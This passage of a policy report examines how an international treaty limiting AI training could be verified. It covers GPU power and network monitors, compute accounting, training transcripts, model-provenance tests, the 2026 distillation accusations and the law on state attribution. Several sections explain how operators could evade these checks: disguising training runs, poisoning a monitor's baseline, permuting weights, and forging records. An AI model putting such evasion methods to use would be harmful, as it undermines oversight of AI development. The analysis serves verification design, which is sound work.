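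Sensors closer to the chips have identified workloads accurately in the laboratory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 open AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished between training, answering queries and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It also detected at least 99% of training under three of the four ways of disguising it. Under the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, which an extra test raised to at least 98%.

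In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) proposes that the inspector record only the work that the company has declared and treat anything else as suspect. A program trained to recognise particular ways of hiding undeclared work may miss a new one. On one H200 GPU, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among answers to customers, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

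That rate is for one chip, so a site with 20,000 monitored chips would produce over 2,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on thousands of chips at once. A large run would cause this, but a harmless software update might too. A real alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, even a training job that threw away all its results set off the monitor. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which is a reason to investigate and may have an innocent explanation.

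The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the declared work, the monitor may classify later training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore have to witness the recording and test the monitor afterwards by running their own training.

All these sensors have to be installed before the run, which is a serious limitation in A's case. A meter that B accepts after the accusation will record only what the site does from then on.

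#### What inspectors could find afterwards

If B let inspectors in today, they could count the chips, compare the serial numbers with sales records, seal the machines and copy the logs. This would establish almost beyond dispute how much computing the site could do. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further by having inspectors continuously verify how chips are used at declared sites.

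The logs are more useful than the chip count but less trustworthy, because the company wrote them. In principle, the chips could produce better logs. Baker and colleagues think that signed certificates from the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, because every other method has to infer from outside what a chip did. Developers have already released a limited version, but security is a problem. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in features of this kind, counting both its own and AMD's. If the flaws are in the hardware, the chips may have to be replaced, and replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Until B's chips are much more secure, a certificate from one of them is only somewhat better than an ordinary log.

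Network taps avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would compute hashes of all the traffic, and inspectors could later pick a hash at random and demand the data behind it. A separate secure facility would then check whether the declared work produced that data.

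The number of checks is surprisingly small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random,

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whatever the size of the data centre. For a run that took up 0.8% of B's computing, as in the earlier example, about 400 checks would give the same chance, provided that the records covered all of B's computing and each run's share of the records matched its share of the computing.

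But taps at the edge of the site are meant to stop a company from secretly sending out the results of a hidden run, so they might not detect a run whose results never leave the building. Taps between the chips would help A more. Chips in a single training run have to keep exchanging updates, while chips working on separate runs have no reason to exchange anything. A log of which chips exchanged data could therefore provide direct evidence about B's claim of many small runs.

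None of this equipment would have been in B's data centre. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had a specification and expected a small team to build a demonstration device in a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200s. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks such tools and publishes both failures and successes.

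A simpler measure would make large runs impractical instead of recording them. Inspectors could allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips, and require slow ones between groups. The slow links would be enough for sending answers to customers but not for ordinary large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It could also help an innocent B, which otherwise struggles to prove that no run took place. The measure is weaker against newer training methods, which let separate groups of chips work alone for long periods and exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall finds that splitting a run across a fairly small number of groups adds little to the total computing needed, unless memory and bandwidth are very restricted.

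#### People who were there

A training run on thousands of chips involves engineers, managers, technicians and suppliers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Nobody has measured how often insiders report violations of this kind, or how often they report falsely.

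An engineer's testimony is nevertheless the evidence most likely to help A now. An engineer who described one continuous run and its rough size could prove it on the balance of probabilities if messages from the time supported the account and the engineer had no visible motive to lie. A second independent witness could help A meet a higher standard. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can credibly confirm their employers' claims. The same protection could help B if its claims are true, though a judge would want to know whether B's engineers felt free to contradict them.

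### Did a declared run stay within the limit?

Suppose B changes its defence. It now admits that the company trained M at the site, using 20,000 chips for 30 days, but says the run was too small to report. Inspectors have counted the chips. The manufacturer's specifications give each a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and both sides accept the dates. The amount of computing is

number of chips × top speed × utilisation × seconds

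Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum computing speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. It is always well below 100%, because chips sit idle while data arrives, other chips finish their work or repairs are made. A says utilisation was 40%, and B says 15%.

| Utilisation | Total computing | Compared with the limit of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (A) | 2.1 × 10^25 | About twice the limit |
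| 19.3% | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the limit |
| 15% (B) | 7.8 × 10^24 | 22% below the limit |

The two governments agree on everything except one percentage, and the verdict depends on it.

Public figures favour A, though not overwhelmingly. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024, and Google researchers estimated that OpenAI achieved about 21% with GPT-3 in 2020. So 15% would be poor for a recent run but isn't absurd, especially if the company had never trained anything so large. A judge who thought every figure from 15% to 40% equally likely would put the chance of a breach at 83%. A would win on the balance of probabilities on that evidence, but the evidence would be far from conclusive, and reliable logs from B could reverse the result.

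Experts may not be able to settle what the best achievable utilisation is for a given job and set of machines. Baker and colleagues list estimating it among the open research problems.

#### Why the electricity bill doesn't settle it

Power readings do not reveal exactly how many operations took place, because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that it varied by a factor of about 25 on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, depending mainly on the precision of the numbers and partly on the data. The operator chooses both, and a power meter does not record them.

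Kimpson and colleagues measured hidden work as a share of what a machine could do at full speed in the declared format. In matched pairs of runs, a machine doing hidden work drew the same total energy as one doing only declared work, yet the hidden work amounted to 19% to 41% of that capacity. The declared work used between 10% and 22%, so B's claimed 15% is in the tested range. For B's site over 30 days, even 19% would be about 10^25 operations, which is the treaty's whole limit. The hidden operations in the test were of a low-precision type that the researchers consider unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch. The result therefore overstates how much useful training a cheat could hide, but the meter is still far too imprecise for this dispute.

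If inspectors can also repeat the declared work, observe the chips' operating speed and make several assumptions about the hidden work, the most that could go undetected falls to 5.9% of capacity. At B's site, that is still about 3 × 10^24 operations, which would just exceed the limit when added to the 7.8 × 10^24 that B admits. The 5.9% is the worst case over all levels of declared work. For a machine as lightly used as B says, the formula gives roughly 4%, which would put the total almost exactly at the limit. Nobody has yet extended these measurements from single chips to a whole data centre, so the figures for B's site are only an illustration.

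#### Accounting for the rest of the capacity

Compute accounting means adding up all the declared work at a site and checking whether enough capacity remains for a violation. B's defence could create a new problem for B under this method. If the machines could have managed 40% and the declared run used only 15%, the 25-point gap amounts to 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The company might have left that capacity idle through bad management, or it might equally have used it for a second run. For this reason, Baker and colleagues list declared work that seems unnecessarily slow as one sign of hidden computing.

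Inspectors can also calculate the total using the rule of six operations per weight per token. Suppose M has 100 billion weights, which inspectors can count if they have the file. B's figure then implies that the company trained M on about 13 trillion tokens, and A's figure implies about 35 trillion. The dispute is now about how much data the company used, which it should be able to document, rather than how efficient its machines were. This is probably the best way to resolve the dispute, provided that inspectors can trust the data records.

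The treaty also has to specify which operations count, because more measurements can't settle that. To save memory, developers often have the chips repeat part of a calculation instead of storing the result. Repeating the whole first pass through the model raises the number of operations per weight and token from six to eight. B's total would then rise from 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 and exceed the limit if the treaty counts every operation a chip performs, but B would stay below the limit if it counts only those the model needs.

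A sensible treaty would avoid much of this argument by presuming a utilisation of, say, 40% and letting the developer prove a lower one. A developer with an unusually inefficient site could give notice anyway, which would be a very small burden. Without such a rule, A has to prove a utilisation figure that only the company measured.

### Did the company use the data and code it declared?

A treaty might forbid training on instructions for making nerve agents, or require developers to use an agreed safety procedure. Power readings and chip counts cannot show whether a developer followed either rule. The usual proposal is for the developer to keep a training transcript, which consists of the code, the data in the order it was used, and snapshots of the weights taken at regular intervals.

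An inspector can check the transcript without repeating the whole run:

1. Before any dispute, the developer deposits hashes of the code, data and snapshots, so that it can't change them later.
2. The inspector chooses some stretches of the run at random.
3. Starting from the snapshot at the beginning of each stretch, a trusted computer repeats the training with the stated code and data.
4. The inspector compares the resulting weights with the next snapshot. They should match closely, though perhaps not exactly, because different machines can round numbers differently.

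Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, "proof-of-learning", in 2021. According to *OVIG* (2026), the developer records which data went into each training step and saves intermediate states of the model, so that a verifier can replay selected steps. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to international rules by having the chips themselves save occasional snapshots for inspectors. In the same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed "proof-of-training-data", which adds tests of how well a model has memorized recent training data.

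Forged records have fooled some early schemes, so Baker and colleagues treat re-running as only part of the answer and call for further tests that detect invented code and data. According to Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tests based on memory can support a claim that the developer used the declared data, but they are poor at detecting whether it also used other data. If the treaty bans certain data, inspectors need to find those additions.

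#### What a few hundred checks can show

If *n* random checks all succeed, an inspector can be 95% sure that less than 3/*n* of the material is false. *If you can't trust then verify* applies this rule to data centres. Suppose the company divides its 30-day run into 10,000 stretches of about four minutes each. After 300 successful checks, the inspector could be 95% sure that less than 1% of the transcript was false. Those checks would repeat 3% of the run, which would take the original machines about 22 hours.

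This is strong evidence about the size of a run. A company that had performed 2.1 × 10^25 operations would have to leave out about 60% of the work to support B's figure. If the transcript starts from random weights, a gap that large should show up within a few checks. If the hashes were deposited before the dispute, a successful test could meet the clear and convincing standard and perhaps a higher one, though some risk of forgery would remain.

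The same test is unlikely to detect a small amount of forbidden data. If the company used such data in only one of the 10,000 stretches, three hundred checks would have a 3% chance of finding it, so a clean result would hardly change the probability of a breach. Inspectors would have to search the whole declared dataset and also rule out undeclared additions, which requires a continuous record instead of a sample.

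Liu and Sharma offer something closer to that. Their system adds a compact fingerprint of the model to a signed chain of records at every training step, and it replays some steps at random. A verifier can later check whether a particular item was in the training data. In a test on a model with about 2 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer and needed up to 11% more memory. Those are modest increases, and the result is one of the most promising so far. But M is fifty times larger than the model tested. Liu and Sharma also designed the system mainly to make published research more trustworthy, and their practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected piece of software on its own machines. A government has far more means to tamper with it than a dishonest researcher does.

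Mathematical proofs could in principle remove the need to trust that software. The developer would produce a proof that it had carried out each step correctly, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. But *OVIG* finds that current systems require too much computation for routine training of large models. One of the faster systems Liu and Sharma review takes just under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights, a ten-thousandth of M's size.

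#### A place to repeat the work

Re-running also needs a computer that both governments trust, because B won't send M's weights abroad and A has no reason to believe results from a machine that B controls. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". One scheme that Harack and colleagues consider workable needs a jointly verified data centre and purpose-built checking equipment in ordinary data centres.

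*If you can't trust then verify* describes a possible compromise. Each side would bring its own computers to a sealed room at the data centre and connect them only by optical fibre. Splitters on the fibre would let both sides see everything that left the room, and the only output would be a signed verdict. This is still a proposal, and its designer intended it for checking answers given to customers. Training is harder to check, because repeating one stretch might require restoring the entire data centre to its original configuration. In the example, 20,000 chips would then bring in no revenue for 22 hours, and preparing them could take longer.

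A failed replay would show that the transcript was inaccurate, but the cause could be a forged record, a software bug or a missing file. B might then be in breach of a duty to keep accurate records, but A would still have to prove what the company actually trained M on.

An undeclared run would have no deposited hashes. The company could write a transcript after the accusation, but it would have a strong motive to make it fit B's defence, so a tribunal should give the transcript little weight unless replays succeeded under close supervision. Successful replays that started from random weights would also count heavily against the claim that M came from A's model. If the company kept no transcript, the remaining technical evidence would be M itself.

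## Evidence about which model another was derived from

Even if State B's company kept no training records, an expert may still find evidence of model M's origin in M itself, because a model derived from another usually keeps traces of it. Which traces to look for depends on how State A thinks the company made M, and on whether the expert can examine M's weights or only query it.

### Four kinds of resemblance

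| M's relation to A's model | How it comes about | Should a treaty forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | Someone takes the file of weights | Yes, unless the owner agreed |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Someone takes the weights and trains them further, usually on much less data | Yes, unless the owner agreed |
| Distilled model | Someone trains a different model on the answers of A's model | Only in some forms |
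| Independent lookalike | Someone trains a model from a random start, on similar data | No |

The owner's consent matters because many descendants are lawful. Meta, for example, lets others build on its Llama models if they follow its licence.

A ban on distillation would be harder to write. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the web contains so much AI-written text that a company could train on answers from A's model without asking it a question. A workable rule would have to be narrower, such as a ban on collecting a rival's answers on a large scale through false accounts.

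### With both sets of weights

Matching hashes prove that one model is an identical copy of another, but proving that one model is descended from another takes a statistical test. Experts try to disprove the null hypothesis, which here is that the two models are unrelated. They calculate a p-value, the probability of getting evidence at least this strong if the null hypothesis were true.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, took as their null hypothesis that the two models started from independent sets of random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small calculating units, and their numbering is arbitrary. Two models with separate random starts have no reason to use unit 500 for similar work, but a descendant inherits its parent's numbering. The test has four steps:

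1. Pair each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the same layer of the other, choosing the best overall match.
2. Check how closely the numbers of the paired units agree.
3. Calculate how likely that much agreement would be if the pairing were random.
4. Combine the results from all the layers.

If a layer had only ten units, all ten would match in the right order by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. A layer in the models Zhu and colleagues tested has about 11,000 units, so a complete match by chance is far less likely.

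Researchers ran a statistical test for relatedness on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10^-307. These included pairs with Llemma, which its developers made by training a Llama 2 model on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. It did not wrongly link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts.

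An owner can defeat this test by rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that lines up the units before comparing them. It still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch, and it can compare models of different designs. For example, it showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. But the p-values from this version have no mathematical guarantee. The researchers rely instead on a check of 141 unrelated pairs, whose results were spread out evenly, as true p-values would be. That is reassuring, but 141 pairs are too few to show how often the test would give unrelated models a p-value as low as one in a million.

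Both versions count a distilled model as unrelated, because its training starts from its own random weights. A negative result could therefore help clear B's company of taking A's weights, but it wouldn't rule out that the company trained M on answers from A's model.

### With questions only

B may refuse to let anyone examine the weights. If M is available to the public, however, A can question it without B's permission.

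Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether a suspect model agrees with its alleged parent more often than with a set of unrelated "control" models. The null hypothesis is that it does not. They gave every model the same random prompts, up to 3,000, and compared only the first token of each model's output. On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it detected 80% to 90% of the derived models.

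Suppose M agrees with A's model on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 36%. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

0.04 ÷ √(2 × 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 3.2

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0007. The gap is therefore almost certainly real, but it may have an innocent cause. If the two companies trained on similar data, their models would also agree unusually often. With 30,000 prompts the p-value would fall below 10^-23, yet this explanation would be just as plausible as before. Nikolić and colleagues saw the effect in practice. When they used more prompts, the share of correct positive results fell, because the test began to detect similarities that had nothing to do with descent.

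The reliability of a positive result also depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the positive results on the more varied collection were correct. If A chose the controls, B should be able to add its own.

A newer test looks for shared mistakes, as a teacher does when two pupils hand in the same wrong answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, pick 40 multiple-choice questions on which the alleged parent consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. They then count how often the suspect model makes the same mistakes. On 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older tests, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, detected only 7% to 19% at the same false-alarm rate. The older tests did much better when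 every model received its questions in the same format, so part of their weakness was sensitivity to question format.

If 5% of suspect models are descendants, as in the earlier worked example, a positive result from this test would make descent about 82% likely. That would meet the usual figure for clear and convincing evidence, but the 1% false-alarm rate is based on only about seven false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to evade the test. They say the test should never be the only basis for attributing a model or taking action against its owner.

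#### Traces of training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant. They therefore looked for traces of the order of the parent's training data. A model retains data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training, and developers normally shuffle their data at random. A second model trained separately, even on exactly the same data, should therefore show no trace of the first model's order.

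The null hypothesis is that M is independent of A's training run, including the shuffled order of the training data. A's experts measure the probability M assigns to each passage in a sample of that data and check whether passages that came later in training have higher probabilities. The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for one family of models and 5 million for others. Across more than 40 fine-tuned descendants, the p-value was about 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. The test also strongly suggested that the developers of a popular research model had trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one listed in its documentation.

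A would have to reveal some of its training data to use this method, though it could reveal only something harmless, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A could also cheat by querying M first, sorting the passages by how well M has memorized them, and presenting the result as its own training order. The evidence is therefore convincing only if A deposited a hash of the order before it had access to M.

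### Traces of distillation

Existing methods for detecting distillation often depend on a watermark that the model's owner added in advance, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). In one common type, a secret key steers the random choices a model makes between suitable words. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but a model trained on many such answers picks up a faint version of it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a related method, in which the owner favours words from a secret "green list" and later checks whether the suspect model overuses them.

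In October 2026 researchers at Meta reported much better detection in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026). They compare the real key with decoy keys that the owner never used. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model's answers contain no information about the real key. If the real key fits the answers better than each of 999 decoys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

In a trial on 1,200 models distilled from a single teacher, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark was the easiest kind to find and 45% when it was the hardest, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%. Even at the 45% detection rate, a positive result would raise an initial 5% chance of distillation to about 96%. But the largest distilled model had 8.2 billion weights, about a twelfth as many as M, and further training on unmarked text made the watermark harder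 to find.

A positive result would show that M had learned from watermarked text, but not who had collected the text. The company might have taken it from web pages where other people had posted answers from A's model. Text gathered this way might not leave a detectable trace, but B could still raise the possibility as a defence, and A would need records of the company's own requests to answer it.

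Those records would also be useful if A had never used a watermark. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained 50 practice models on a teacher's written reasoning and 50 others on plain reference answers to the same questions, and checked which group a suspect resembled. Using 500 questions, they detected every distilled suspect and made no false accusations. With 50 models in the comparison group, however, the p-value cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, and they would need 999 models to reach 0.001.

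The method also assumes that the accuser knows which questions the suspect's owner asked and how the owner trained the model. The comparison models had no other teacher, so the study doesn't show whether the test would wrongly identify A's model as the source if the owner had distilled M from somebody else's.

### What a p-value can prove

If a test gives a p-value of 0.02, the chance that B is not a descendant also depends on how common descendants are, as with the alarms discussed earlier, so it need not be 2%. If 5% of suspected models are descendants and a test with a 2% false positive rate detects all of them, about 72% of the models it flags are descendants.

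The tribunal also needs to know how many tests A ran. If A checked 50 unrelated models at the 2% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false match, and it could present that match without mentioning the other 49 results. A should have to disclose every test, including those on models it never alleged were copies.

A p-value of 10^-300 makes the evidence look more certain than it is. It excludes coincidence, but not a mislabelled file, a fault in the test's code or a false record of A's training order. If there is one chance in a thousand that someone mixed up the files, the tribunal can be at most about 99.9% certain, however small the p-value.

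Most of these tests also don't show which model was derived from the other. The weight tests would give much the same result if M came from A's model, if A's model came from M, or if both came from a third. Hashes that each company deposited as it trained, or a training transcript, could show which model existed first. The order of the training data is more helpful, because M would be very unlikely to reflect the random order of A's data unless it depended on A's run. This again assumes that A's record is genuine.

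A p-value cannot show whether A's company gave permission. B's company might have a licence, or might have bought the weights from a dealer who claimed to have one. A's company would need contracts and messages to rule out both possibilities.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because further training, compression, merging with another model or deliberate disguise can make the traces fainter. Disguising a model's origin may also make it perform worse. In experiments by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the three descendants that came closest to escaping detection had become clearly worse at predicting text. A tribunal should therefore ask how well a test performs on models modified as heavily as M.

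### The distillation accusations of 2026

American accusations of distillation date back at least to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said at the time there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The accusations became much more detailed during 2026.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its Claude models more than 16 million times. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June,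 calling that campaign the largest it knew of.

In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 8 September three American agencies, including the FBI, alleged that six named companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Their advisory listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

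#### What the published evidence shows

In February, Anthropic said that internet addresses and other technical data linked the accounts that sent the requests to the three developers. It said the data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these conclusions, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. But it described the evidence without publishing the logs, so outsiders can't check it.

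The account contains less evidence that the developers trained models on the answers, and no statistical test of the Chinese models. A company might query a rival's model to compare it with its own, or let its programmers use it for everyday work. Anthropic also says that some resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so the total traffic from a customer account may overstate what the developer took.

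These explanations don't fit MiniMax well. Thirteen million exchanges are far more than ordinary testing would need, and their timing matched the company's public product plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The case against DeepSeek is weaker. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models in 2025, so 150,000 exchanges could have taught a model particular skills but can hardly account for a whole model.

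| Claim | Main published support | Standard it would probably meet |
|---|---|---|
| The three developers questioned Claude on a large scale | Anthropic's description of account and technical data | Reasonable grounds, and more if a neutral expert confirmed the logs |
| MiniMax trained a model on the answers | Volume, type of request and timing | Reasonable grounds |
| DeepSeek did the same | Type of request | Suspicion, or slightly more |
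| China broke an obligation to the United States | Anthropic's terms of service and access restrictions | None, because these don't bind China |

The September advisory would strengthen the case considerably if the agencies had their own evidence, but much less if they relied mainly on the companies' logs. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. Account data alone can't prove this separate claim.

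The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly governments can make accusations that go beyond the evidence. Moonshot released the model on 16 July. Within a week the American government had accused it of developing Kimi K3 by covertly distilling one of Anthropic's models, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Hours after the White House's accusation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's own systems, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Brockman's caution was about OpenAI's models, so it doesn't contradict the charge about Anthropic's, but it does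 suggest that a model's origin is hard to judge in the first few days.

#### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered on 27 July that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), it argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as leading American ones and that some led the world in certain fields. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that on 9 September the ministry called distillation a neutral, commonly used technique and threatened countermeasures.

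The argument about timing is weak because a developer can distil an older American model, or switch to a new one within a day, and still release its own product at about the same time as its rivals. The double standard, if real, affects whether distillation is wrong, but it doesn't show that the Chinese companies didn't do it. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* points out that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies while also arguing that it is widespread in both countries.

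The legal objection is much stronger. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that companies can misuse, and its complaint rests on its own terms of service and its ban on access from China. Breaking those rules may give Anthropic a claim against the companies, but no known agreement between the American and Chinese governments forbids that conduct. Anthropic also used its account of the distillation to argue for keeping American chip export controls, so an international court would want confirmation from a source with no such interest.

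Better evidence may be available in later disputes. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. Kimi K3 came out in July, too early to have been trained on those models' output. If Anthropic accuses a developer of deriving a newer model from Claude, it could let neutral experts test that model for the watermark and compare the result with the request logs.

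## When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Suppose everyone accepts that a company in State B trained model M in one run above 10^25 FLOP. State A can still lose its case against B if the treaty covers only a state's own runs, because the company is not a party to the treaty.

International law does not hold states responsible for everything their citizens and companies do. The International Law Commission explains in the commentary to its 2001 articles that this is partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The Commission cites a case from 1923, when gunmen in Greece killed the Italian head of a commission that was marking out the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists advising the League of Nations said that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the killers.

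A can therefore win by proving either that the run was B's own act or that B had a duty to do something about the run and failed to do it.

### Proving that the run was B's act

Article 4 makes a state responsible for what its organs do, including every ministry, army unit and town council, even when the activity is commercial. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even if the officials were disobeying orders. Spain argued in 1898 that without this rule there would usually be "no practical way of proving" whether an agent had acted on orders.

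Article 5 covers bodies that aren't state organs but have public powers under the state's law, and only while they use those powers. If a railway company has its own police, the state answers for their arrests but not for the company's ticket sales. Training a commercial model is more like selling tickets, so Article 5 probably doesn't make the state responsible for it.

Most technology companies fall outside both articles, so A would usually need Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. State ownership of the company is not enough by itself. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not hold Iran responsible for a state-owned oil company's seizure of property, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals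 have held states responsible where the government used its control of a company to get a particular result.

Article 11 applies if a state adopts someone else's conduct as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and the International Court of Justice held that this decision made the occupation an act of Iran. Approval alone is usually not enough, so a minister does not adopt the run by congratulating the company on M. A government that takes over an unfinished run and keeps it secret has probably adopted it.

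The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not cover questions of evidence. The Iran-United States tribunal required "reasonable certainty" about who the actors were and how they were connected with the state. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice required that it be fully convinced of attribution, the same standard it applied to the killings.

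### Effective control and overall control

The hardest disputes under Article 8 concern how closely a government must control a group. In Nicaragua's case in 1986, the Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contra rebels, but not for everything the contras did. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the violations. Money, weapons and even general control over a dependent force were not enough.

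The UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It required only "overall control" of an armed force, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the force's operations as well as paying and equipping it. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was trying an individual and needed to know which rules of war applied, whereas the Court was deciding what a state was responsible for.

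In 2007 the Court kept its own test. It accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but thought it stretched state responsibility too far. Belgrade had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the Court found no proof that Belgrade had instructed or directed the killings at Srebrenica.

| Test | What A must show | Evidence that might be enough |
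|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Officials told the company to carry out this run | A written order, or a contract that specifies the run |
| Effective control | Officials directed the run itself | Messages in which officials approve its start, its size or its concealment |
| Overall control | Officials helped to plan and supervise the company's work in general | Grants, seats on the board and minutes of regular planning meetings |

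Suppose B's industry ministry paid for half the data centre, has a director on the company's board and reviews its research plans every three months. A could build a respectable case under the looser test from company filings and budget papers. But it would have almost no evidence under the Court's test, because none of those documents mentions the run. A would need internal messages or an official willing to testify.

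The argument for overall control is that a government can escape responsibility under the Court's test by working through a company and keeping its orders off paper. But many governments now subsidise AI companies, buy from them and discuss their plans with them. Overall control could make all those governments answerable for runs they had never heard of. The Court's test is better for a charge that B itself carried out a secret run, provided B also has a duty to supervise its companies.

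### Proving that B failed to act

Many treaties require states to prevent harm by others, or to exercise due diligence, which means taking the care reasonably expected of a government in their position. If a government fails to do this, its omission counts as the state's own conduct. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, use the example of cyber operations to argue that attributing such an omission is far more straightforward than states seem to realise. The accusing state doesn't have to show that the company acted for the accused state, because the claim is about what the accused state's own regulators and ministers failed to do.

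If the AI treaty contains such a duty, A's argument has these steps:

1. B had to take reasonable measures to prevent undeclared large runs on its territory.
2. An undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP took place there.
3. B knew, or should have known, that there was a serious risk of such a run.
4. B had measures available that might have stopped or revealed it.
5. B did not take them.

The second step is as hard as before, but the others require A to prove facts that leave more public traces than a secret order does. A can read B's laws, count its inspectors and find out who approved the data centre's power supply. Because A only has to show that B "should have known", it does not have to prove what any minister knew. A can also prove knowledge indirectly, as Britain did in the Corfu Channel case.

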